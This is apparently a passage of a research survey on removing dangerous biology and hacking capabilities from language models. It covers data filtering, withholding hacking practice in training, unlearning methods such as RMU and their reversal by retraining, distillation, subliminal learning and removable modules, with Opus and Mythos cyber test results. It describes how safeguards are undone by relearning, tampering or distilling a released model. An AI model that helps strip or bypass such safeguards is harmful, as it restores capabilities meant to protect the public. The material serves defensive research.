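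Chen and colleagues built six classifiers. The most accurate on sample documents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. With that check added, the filter no longer worked, and the trained model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the samples, which language models had written, were unlike real web pages. Accuracy on samples appears to be a poor guide to how a filter will affect the finished model.

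Developers have used filtering most visibly for open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss in 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Filtering and the omission of hacking practice together lowered Kimi's score on Moonshot's hacking test by less than ten points, whereas filtered models in some of the biology experiments scored at chance level. Hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which a developer can't remove from a model that it wants to sell to programmers.

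### Choosing a filter before the tests

The main practical objection to filtering is that a developer has to choose the filter before pretraining, but tests for dangerous abilities come later. OpenAI already had a trained model when it judged that Astra might be Critical, so filtering the data would have meant retraining from scratch.

The developer still has some basis for this choice. Safety frameworks name the fields of concern in advance, and the developer knows how its previous model scored in each. If that model was already over a threshold in biology, the next one very likely will be too. But the developer can't easily predict how broad the filter has to be. It can try out filters on small models, though the experience of Chen and colleagues suggests that it will have to train and test those models, not just check the classifier.

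Filtering adds little computation to training. The most computationally demanding arrangement in *Deep Ignorance* added 0.83%. At that rate, filtering saves computation on average if the chance of having to repeat the whole run without it is greater than about 1 in 120. The larger drawback is that the model lacks knowledge that people who develop vaccines or study outbreaks may need. A developer that filters its only run can also test whether the released version crosses the threshold, but it can't tell how much of the result is due to the filter because it has no unfiltered model for comparison.

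A company that wants both a filtered and a full model can avoid paying for a second full training run if it trains the filtered model first, then continues training a copy on the removed text. If it trains the full model first, it must either start again with filtered data or rely on unlearning, which tends to leave the capability recoverable. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* recommends training the filtered model first for hosted models, with the filtered version for the public and the full one for trusted users, and finds that this would be reasonably efficient. The protein experiments support the idea at a small scale. After retraining on the missing sequences and some further fine-tuning, the largest filtered model was practically as good on viral proteins as one trained on unfiltered data. Another approach, training removable modules, aims to produce both versions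 in a single run.

The ease of adding knowledge back to a filtered model makes this plan practical for the developer, but it also helps an attacker. Adding the knowledge back should be harder for an outsider, who has less computing power and no ready-made collection of the right texts. But the filter produces such a collection, and the developer has to keep it to build the full model. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to release theirs. A company that publishes a filtered model's weights would have to guard the removed documents about as closely as the full model, because a thief could use them to add the knowledge back.

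## Leaving dangerous skills out of training

Filtering stops a model from reading about a dangerous subject. A developer can also let the model read about the subject but not practice it during reinforcement learning. For example, the developer could leave out hacking exercises, in which the model receives a program with a security flaw, tries to take control of it, and earns a reward if an automatic check confirms that the attack worked.

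The developer decides which exercises to include after pretraining, later than it would choose a filter, so it can first test what the model already knows. Leaving exercises out saves computing power, and the developer can later train a copy for trusted users on them. A more active approach is to suppress the skill during training, as Glarou and Jaggi did with medical knowledge.

Anthropic has tried both approaches with its Opus models, which anyone can use, while reserving its Mythos models for selected partners.

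### Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, in which a small group of organisations use its model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Anthropic planned to limit that model's release and test new safeguards on less capable models first, starting with Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April. Anthropic wrote that while training Opus 4.7 it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them more than its other abilities.

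It is hard to tell how well this worked. Opus 4.7 passed 48.6% of the expert-level hacking tasks set by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But Opus 4.7 was less capable in general, so it would probably have scored lower anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is a slightly better comparison. Opus 4.7 beat it on several benchmarks in a chart Anthropic published, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), but GPT-5.4 passed more of the institute's hacking tasks (52.4%). Reducing Opus 4.7's hacking skills more than its other skills would produce this pattern, but the gap is small and the two companies' models differ in many other ways.

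Anthropic withheld training focused on hacking from its next two Opus models, according to Quartz (2026). Opus 4.8 came out shortly before Mythos 5, while Anthropic was still preparing stronger safeguards for Mythos-class models. Opus 5 followed on 24 July. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 that it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks, and that any skill it has in this area probably comes from general improvements. The word "deliberately" allows for incidental training, since programming practice usually includes finding and fixing bugs, and some bugs are security flaws.

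### The models' scores

Anthropic tested Opus 5 against Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 with the safeguards switched off. In its Firefox 147 test, a model receives crashes that an earlier Claude model found in that version of the browser. Mozilla has since fixed the underlying flaws. The model must develop an exploit, a working attack, that reads a secret and copies it to another folder. It gets five trials for each of 50 categories of crash, and earns half marks for controlling a register, a small storage location in the processor. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so a full exploit here would not be enough to take over an ordinary user's computer.

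The OSS-Fuzz test gives the model less help, with no clues about where the flaws are. It uses about 830 points at which a tester can feed input into open-source programs. The model earns the lowest passing grade by causing a memory error that crashes the program, and the top grade by taking control of what the program does next.

Anthropic also used two tests from other organisations. ExploitBench supplies 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the patches that fix them. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, consists of attacks with many dependent steps in simulated networks. Anthropic ran nine of its scenarios.

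| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: trials with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Firefox 147: trials with at least half marks | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the top grade | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: average success rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

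Opus 5 almost matched Mythos 5 on the early steps of an attack but fell behind on the later ones. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 earned at least half marks in 218 trials and Mythos 5 in 225. Opus 5 went on to a full exploit in 60% of those trials, compared with 98% for Mythos 5 and 13% for Opus 4.8. The OSS-Fuzz counts are small. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 earned 17 top grades between them, and two equally good models would split that many at least this unevenly about one time in 20. But Mythos 5 also led on full exploits in the other tests.

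The Firefox percentages measure how often Opus 5 succeeds, not what share of the browser's flaws it can exploit. Part of the task is to work out which crashes are useful, so a model can succeed repeatedly with the same few. When Anthropic removed the two easiest bugs from its earlier test of Mythos Preview, the model still made some progress in 85.2% of trials but produced a full exploit in only 4.4%, according to hugobowne's *Firefox 147*, an online summary.

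### Why exploiting lagged behind finding

Finding a flaw takes skills used constantly in ordinary programming, such as reading code, working out how it handles unusual input and noticing a missing check. To exploit the flaw, an attacker has to turn a crash into reliable control over the computer's memory, then get past defences such as the random placement of programs and data. Few ordinary programming jobs involve this specialised work, so leaving out hacking practice in training should weaken a model's ability to exploit flaws more than its ability to find them. Anthropic presented the gap between these abilities in Opus 5 as deliberate, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*.

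In an earlier round of ExploitBench, Anthropic found that every language model tested could trigger the flaws it was given. Only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress toward controlling memory inside V8's sandbox, and escaping that sandbox was the next large obstacle.

However, Opus 5 may be further behind Mythos 5 at finding flaws than its OSS-Fuzz score suggests. Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, earned 17 top grades on the test, but Anthropic reports that it caused a crash or worse on only 78.7% of targets, slightly fewer than Mythos 5 or Opus 5. All three models score about 80% despite their different strengths, so the test has probably stopped registering improvements. Mythos 5 could be better than Opus 5 at finding harder flaws without this test showing it. The Firefox test can't settle the question because it gives the models the crashes to start from.

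Opus 5 came closer to Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws when the test gave more help. It produced three-quarters as many full exploits as Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, which supplies the flaw and its patch. It produced about three-fifths as many on the Firefox test, which supplies only crashes, and less than a third as many on OSS-Fuzz. The tests also have different targets, so help may not be the only cause. But if the pattern holds, leaving dangerous skills out of training protects least against attackers who use published flaws to target unpatched computers.

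On ExploitGym, a public collection of 869 real flaws that a model has to exploit, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours but fell behind when both had six, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5*.

### How much of the skill general ability brings back

The best evidence that general ability can make up for missing practice comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5. Anthropic withheld hacking practice from both, yet full exploits rose from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench and from 22 to 131 on Firefox. Something other than dedicated practice must have caused the rise, and Opus 5 was also much better at programming and long tasks. The UK AI Security Institute similarly concluded from its tests of other companies' models that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder.

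Opus 5's training data may also have contributed. The data runs to May 2026 and includes material that other models generated. It could contain published accounts of recent attacks, or solutions from a model more skilled at hacking, even if Anthropic didn't set out to teach hacking. Anthropic has not disclosed Opus 5's size, architecture, training data or methods, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes, so outsiders can't separate these influences from a general gain in ability.

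The results show that a model's hacking ability can grow quickly without dedicated practice, but not how much further it would have grown with practice, because no public version of Opus 5 differs only in having had it. Mythos 5 is a separate model, so comparing it with Opus 5 provides only a clue. On Anthropic's index of general capability, which combines results from many benchmarks, Opus 5 scored 160.73 and Mythos 5 scored 159.46, a difference well within the margin of error. If the two are about equally capable overall, something more specific must explain why Opus 5 is worse at exploiting flaws.

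Missing practice could be the reason, if Mythos 5 had such practice. But two models with the same average can have different strengths, and Mythos 5 might be better at sustained work on very hard problems. That would also explain its lead on ExploitGym after six hours.

A developer could isolate the effect of leaving out hacking practice without a second pretraining run. It could give two copies of one pretrained model equal amounts of reinforcement learning, using hacking exercises for one and ordinary programming for the other. Moonshot's comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer to this than Anthropic's, but it tested leaving out practice and filtering data together.

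It is also unclear how quickly an outsider could restore the skill. Anthropic tested the finished model but did not report how much a short period of further training on hacking tasks would improve it. Someone who had stolen the weights would find such tasks more easily than the specialised biology texts whose scarcity protects a filtered model. ExploitGym alone offers hundreds of real flaws with an automatic check for success, which is most of what a reinforcement learning environment needs. The thief would still need the computing power and expertise to train a very large model.

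### Attacks on whole networks

The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 on "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. The missing practice made little visible difference on these tests. The institute judged Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview to be similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected company networks once the models had a way in.

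One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Opus 5 finished it in eight of ten attempts. A second range, Doing Life, adds basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine. No model had completed it, but Opus 5 got further than any other, reaching step 22 of 23. It was less consistent than the two Mythos models and completed fewer steps on average. On Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5, though only Mythos Preview had finished the range.

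A likely reason for these results is that the ranges contain common weaknesses, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. A model can get through them by planning well, keeping track of what it has found and recovering from mistakes, which it practises in ordinary long tasks. It has less need to build new exploits for well-protected software. However, Mythos 5 kept a clear lead on CyScenarioBench, which also tests long operations but includes defensive monitoring that responds to the attacker. The institute's ranges recorded suspicious activity, but nobody acted on it. The institute's results therefore apply to poorly defended networks, and Opus 5 could do worse against an active security team.

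### The rise of Opus 5.5

Because Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 on some tests, Anthropic did not rely on the omission alone. It gave Opus 5 classifiers similar to those on Claude Fable 5, except that Opus 5's allow users to look for flaws in source code. The omission also did not determine the model's formal rating, since Anthropic placed even the stronger Mythos 5.1 in cyber Tier 1. That tier is for models that help with known methods of attack but still need human input for large operations. Tier 2 is for models that can run whole operations alone and develop new means of attack.

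The gap between the Opus and Mythos models closed with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test reported there, though Anthropic saw no sign that the model could develop new kinds of attack. Anthropic's summary of Opus 5's cyber results mentions the lack of specific cyber training, but the one for Opus 5.5 does not. If Anthropic left out that training again, general progress made up for the omission within two months of Opus 5's release. If Anthropic included it, the results don't show how long the effect of leaving it out would have lasted.

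Within three and a half months of Mythos 5's release on 9 June, the public could use an Opus model, with classifiers in place, whose underlying hacking ability was at least as great. A developer that relies on leaving hacking practice out of training would need to test each new model, because a later model can be much better at hacking even with the same omission.

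## Unlearning and distillation after training

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a finished model would have to repeat much of the training to filter the data or leave out practice at the dangerous tasks. It can instead try to remove the ability by editing the weights, usually through unlearning. Unlearning needs a *forget set* of text on the dangerous subject and a *retain set* that represents what the model should keep. Researchers first developed it for privacy, to delete the influence of particular people's data. Removing a whole field of knowledge is harder, because the field shares most of its vocabulary and concepts with harmless fields.

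### How RMU scrambles a subject

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an unlearning method that became the standard point of comparison, and WMDP, a test of 4,157 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. O'Brien and colleagues later used the test's biology questions. To avoid publishing dangerous information, Li, Pan and colleagues asked about knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms part of it. They held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute.

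The method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). As a model reads, each layer of the network turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. RMU fine-tunes the model so that the activations become useless on dangerous text but stay the same on ordinary text. The training minimises a loss, or measure of error, with two terms:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

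L_forget = average over the forget set of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over the retain set of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) stands for the activations for token t at one chosen layer, and h₀(t) for those in a frozen copy of the original model. The double bars measure distance. The vector u points in a random direction, fixed throughout training, and the number c sets how far along it the target, c·u, lies. The forget term shrinks as the activations for every dangerous token move towards this same meaningless target. The retain term grows if the activations for ordinary text drift from those of the original model. A smaller α makes the model forget more thoroughly but does more damage to its other knowledge.

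After this training, the later layers receive noise instead of the information they need about the subject. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) showed mathematically that this lowers the model's confidence in the tokens it produces, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

An early version of Li and colleagues' paper described a related method, CUT, with a less arbitrary target. CUT compared the model's activations for "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a subject, and pushed the model in the novice direction. RMU replaced that target with the random vector.

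RMU looks successful in ordinary tests. It lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters, from 64.4% to 29.9%, where guessing gives 25%. The model's score on MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge, fell by only one percentage point. These figures come from Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. But the MMLU average does not show the damage to neighbouring subjects. Li and colleagues found that CUT also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. They suggested letting approved virologists and security professionals use the original model.

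### Retraining brings the knowledge back

Li and colleagues had some evidence that the knowledge was gone. Before CUT, an automated jailbreak extracted answers from a 34-billion-parameter model within 50 rounds of optimisation. With CUT applied, the model still produced gibberish after 2,500 rounds. However, they tested only one question from each of two fields and used an attack that had not been adapted to unlearning.

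Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a stricter test. They count a fact as removed if the weights after unlearning would look the same had the fact been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed that date, the weights should look no different from those of a model that had learned 1949 and then unlearned it.

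To estimate whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model's weights, researchers had a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts. They then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Since the facts are unrelated, learning some of them should not teach the model the others. If its score on the remaining fifth rises anyway, the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

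Deeb and Roger calculated a recovery rate by retraining both the unlearned model and the original model, then dividing the unlearned model's score on facts left out of the retraining by the original model's score. The rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods they tested, including RMU, when unlearning had reduced the model's other performance by no more than 5%. For two of the methods, the rate was much lower when the facts were invented birthdays that they had recently taught the model. Experiments that insert knowledge and then remove it can therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is.

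Łucki and colleagues compared unlearning with refusal training on the same model. One of the unlearning methods they tested, NPO, trains the model to treat dangerous answers as undesirable. The researchers retrained each version of the model on ten examples that did not contain the tested knowledge.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | Biology score before retraining | Biology score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
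| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% |

The original model scored 64.4%, so RMU lost almost all its effect and did slightly worse than refusal training. With a thousand examples, all three versions recovered fully. On this evidence, RMU is a safeguard on a model that is still capable, as refusal training is, and does not remove the capability from the weights.

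Unlearning still gives some protection in a hosted service, where users can't retrain the model unless the developer offers fine-tuning. Łucki and colleagues also recovered much of the knowledge without changing the weights, but they needed access to the model's internals to develop these attacks.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) concludes that attackers can also easily undo defences built specifically to resist retraining. Filtering the training data remains the stronger baseline, and its advantage over RMU grows with model size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that, at 1.8 billion parameters, RMU withstood about two-thirds as much retraining as document filtering and one-thirteenth as much as token removal.

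### Stronger methods in 2026

Two research groups have since offered similar explanations for why unlearning is so easy to reverse. A model's activations vary much more along some directions than others, and the directions with the most variation carry content common to many texts. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) linked these directions, in a model processing text about dangerous biology, to words such as "virus", "RNA" and even "the". Ordinary unlearning mostly alters these shared directions, so it also damages harmless abilities. Retraining on related text then restores the same directions first.

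Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, derived an approximate formula for this from a simplified model of training:

share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−k·σ²·T)

Here σ² is the variance along a direction, T is the number of retraining steps and k is a constant. When retraining has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 21% of the change along a direction with a tenth of the variance. Unlearning should therefore last longer if it changes low-variance directions, which carry details specific to particular texts.

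Xiao and colleagues' method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the shared directions from the activations before calculating the forget term. They added it to existing methods, including MLP breaking, which makes the outputs of certain parts of the network unrelated to their original values, and CIR, which removes shared directions from the weight updates. They applied Deeb and Roger's test to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

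| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained | Hacking, unlearned | Hacking, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP breaking and CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP breaking, CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The original model scored 64.0% on the biology questions and 57.6% on the hacking questions. With all three techniques, the biology score stayed close to guessing after retraining, and MMLU fell by less than one point. CIR accounts for most of the improvement. MCU adds a useful amount to that but does little by itself. When only MCU was added to RMU, the biology score still rose to 48.7% after retraining.

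*RepSelect*, from a team that includes CIR's developers, also keeps unlearning away from the shared directions. Sondej and colleagues tested it on three models with between 8 and 16 billion parameters and on five subjects, including biology and hacking. After retraining, the drop from the original model's probability of giving the right answer was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best of five older methods. An attacker who knew how RepSelect worked did no better than one who simply retrained the model. A run takes 5 to 20 minutes, so the method needs very little compute compared with pretraining.

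These are the most promising results for unlearning so far, but the attacks were small. In the biology test, Sondej and colleagues retrained each model with ten passes over 282 short texts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens to attack their filtered models. The formula implies that longer retraining recovers more, although Xiao and colleagues also argue that some details would remain unrecoverable. Since *RepSelect* and MCU were measured on different scales, their results don't show which is stronger.

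*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a way to make NPO resist retraining on the biology questions. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) criticizes methods designed to resist tampering in general for leaving the suppressed knowledge in parameters that the developer still releases.

### Distillation into a new network

One way to meet this objection is to train a new network to imitate the unlearned model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* shows why using a new network matters. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically in both languages. The bilingual model still relearned Korean quickly. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, relearned Korean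 about as slowly as the English-only one. The two imitators behaved alike before relearning, so the difference had to come from what earlier training had left in the bilingual model's weights.

A developer with only a full model has no clean model to copy, so it uses a model that has undergone unlearning as the teacher. The student network can train on unfiltered text, including passages on the dangerous subject, but at each token it learns to match the teacher's predicted probabilities rather than the actual next token. If unlearning has made the teacher's predictions uninformative on dangerous passages, the student learns little from them. In the experiments, the developer had to label less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it.

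The student model learns from its teacher's outputs, so a poorly unlearned teacher produces a worse student. In one experiment, researchers tried to remove multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction. A teacher unlearned with RMU had 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. A teacher unlearned with another method had 80% and 1.3%, respectively, and distillation from it worked better.

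Training a student from random weights costs roughly as much as pretraining again. The researchers therefore developed UNDO, which damages a copy of the unlearned model and repairs it through distillation:

starting weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise

The copy is undamaged when α is 0 and is a new random network when α and β are both 1. The repair continues until the student regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted abilities or has gone through the training data once. A higher α makes the unwanted ability harder to relearn, but the repair takes more computing power. At the strongest setting, the unwanted ability was as hard to retrain into the student as into a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and producing the student took 60–80% as much computing power.

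That is still a large cost for a frontier model. The method makes more economic sense when a developer already plans to distil its full model into a smaller, cheaper one for the public, because applying unlearning to the full model first adds little to the total cost.

The evidence is weaker for dangerous knowledge than for Korean and arithmetic. The researchers applied a mild form of UNDO to the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and tested it on WMDP. This slowed relearning, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between safety and general ability. The researchers suspect that they distilled too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. A developer with more computing power could test this, but the small experiments don't show that a frontier model would keep its most advanced abilities after the same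 process.

### Subliminal learning

Distillation can also pass on a teacher's trait through data that has nothing to do with the trait, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 as "subliminal learning". In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a teacher to love owls and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that isn't in the right format, then fine-tune a student on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

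This effect depends heavily on how closely the teacher and student models are related. If it worked equally well for every trait and every student, a developer couldn't make a safe version by training it on a dangerous model's harmless answers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model from Alibaba. They offered a mathematical explanation for models with the same starting weights. Under certain conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about.

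Later experiments found weak transfer between unrelated models too. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on them, a student from the same base model named the cat in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the relationship between teacher and student more systematically in small models. When both came from the same model, 97% of students picked up more of the preference than any student in a comparison group. When they had different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% did. Among those students, the probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model, and by 0.8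 points when they were less closely related.

A taste for owls is much simpler than a dangerous skill, but Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that some skills also transfer. They trained a teacher model to count letters in a phrase, raising its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. A student from the same base model reached 59.8% after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions.

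In another experiment, a teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a task its base model could not do at all. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in those outputs and the student's explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. The skill transferred only when the student was trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to many possible tokens. A student trained only on the teacher's finished text learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about the task.

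Researchers disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to a common fine-tuning shortcut that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. But Tang and colleagues also observed the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model.

For a developer, the riskiest shortcut is to fine-tune an earlier copy of the full model on the full model's outputs after filtering out anything dangerous. Because the teacher and student would share a starting point, the filter might not be enough. Distilling into a randomly initialized network avoids this problem, but UNDO at a low α leaves part of the teacher's weights in the student. UNDO also trains the student on the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than the text it generates.

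The relearning tests in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* are somewhat reassuring. The new networks didn't relearn Korean quickly, but they should have if much of the teacher's hidden Korean had reached them. Also, the teachers in *Beyond Owls* could still use their skills, whereas unlearning suppresses the skill before distillation starts. To find out whether a suppressed skill in a much larger model could pass to a closely related student, a developer would have to test the student itself.

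### Outsiders who distil the released version

Anyone who can query a released version enough times can train another model on its answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of doing this. Their joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges, including "restricted proprietary functionalities", and that some requests went through resellers that concealed their origin. A Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' outputs.

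Neither account measures whether distillation can recover an ability that the developer has withheld from the public. The answer probably depends on how the developer withheld it. If the released version's weights lack the knowledge, a student can't learn it from that version's answers, which is also why an unlearned teacher produces a cleaner student. If the developer only restricts the service, any dangerous answer that gets past the safeguards can be used to train a student. The student has none of the original's classifiers, and its owner can leave refusals out of the training data. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a classifier against distillation as well as its classifiers for dangerous subjects.

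Subliminal learning is unlikely to help outsiders much. They usually start from a different base model and see only the generated text, not the full set of probabilities, and the effect is weak or absent under these conditions. It could help more if an outsider starts from the developer's own open-weight model and that model is closely related to the hosted one.

A more plausible route is for an outsider to distil a released model's general ability, such as its skill at programming and long tasks, from harmless answers, then add the dangerous part from other sources. The released model would shorten the work without giving a dangerous answer. The approach should be easier for hacking than for biology, because training material for hacking is easier to find.

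A developer can look for suspicious accounts and block them. But Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that outsiders can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder to stop. The developer sees only ordinary customers making ordinary requests, and the buyer doesn't appear in its records.

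## Training removable modules so that one run yields several versions

Filtering and unlearning each produce one reduced model, so the developer needs a second model for vetted users. Researchers are trying to get both models from a single pretraining run by concentrating the dangerous knowledge in a known set of weights. The developer could keep those weights for a biosecurity laboratory and delete them for everyone else.

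### Gradient routing

As a model learns to predict text, the training program calculates a gradient for each weight, which is a measure of how changing that weight would affect the loss. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss, so knowledge of any one subject spreads through the network.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form, the update to a weight w from a text x is:

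change in w = −η · m(x, w) · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, η sets the size of each step, and m is the mask. For a text about viruses, m is 1 for the weights set aside for virology and 0 for all others. The whole network still helps to predict the text, but the step changes only the virology weights.

Cloud and colleagues first tried to remove stories about forests from a model of 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. They added neurons to some layers, routed words from the forest stories to them, and deleted the new neurons after training. When every forest story had a label, filtering those stories out of the training data withstood retraining better than routing did. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did, although it also made the model worse at other stories.

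Missing labels hurt a filter because the model learns from every text the filter misses. Cloud and colleagues attribute routing's advantage to an effect they call absorption. The labelled texts build features in the set-aside weights that also help predict unlabelled texts on the same subject, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct. In one experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single position in a model's activations, and that position also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

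A test on a 700-million-parameter model was closer to the problem of weapons knowledge. The researchers routed 20 virology tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA". Deleting the set-aside neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After brief repair training on web text and retraining on two biology samples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text. Routing had concentrated the biology knowledge, but the rest of the network also depended on the deleted neurons.

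### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, dealt with this dependence during training. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, sorts the training text into three groups:

- Text labelled as dangerous updates only the removable weights.
- For some of the text labelled as safe, the program sets the removable weights to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
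- All other text, including anything with an uncertain label, trains the whole network in the usual way.

The researchers measured how much knowledge ends up in the permanent weights by training a model of 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories and then deleting the Spanish module. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If the researchers had instead filtered out the labelled Spanish before training, the model would have learned from all 144 million unlabelled tokens. In larger models, a smaller share of the knowledge ended up in the permanent weights, though the largest model in this comparison had only 64 million parameters.

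The researchers also removed knowledge of biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The removable part consisted of 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer and one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens. The table shows how much less computing an ordinary training run would have needed to predict each kind of text equally well, so a higher figure means a greater loss of ability.

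| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out biology articles | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filtering out biology and neighbouring subjects | about 95% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The figures are negative because the computing saved by filtering went to training on other articles. Masking removed the most biology and harmed neighbouring subjects less than the broad filter did, but it made training on everything else slightly less efficient.

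Masking also resisted retraining about as well as filtering. The model trained with masking and the model with the broad filter each needed 350 steps and 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an ordinary model, while a model unlearned with RMU needed 50 steps. But 92 million tokens is only about two-thirds of the biology text in the original training data, so an attacker with a large enough collection could rebuild the whole capability.

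The main problem for a developer that wants two versions was that the full version, before the deletion, was poor at biology. An ordinary run could have reached the same level in biology with 85% less computing, because the small set of removable weights had not learned the subject well on its own. When Shilov and colleagues enlarged the removable part and let biology text update some shared weights, this figure fell to 30%. The reduced version then kept slightly more biology, so an ordinary run could have matched it with 88% less computing instead of 99% less.

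### GRAM: a core and its modules

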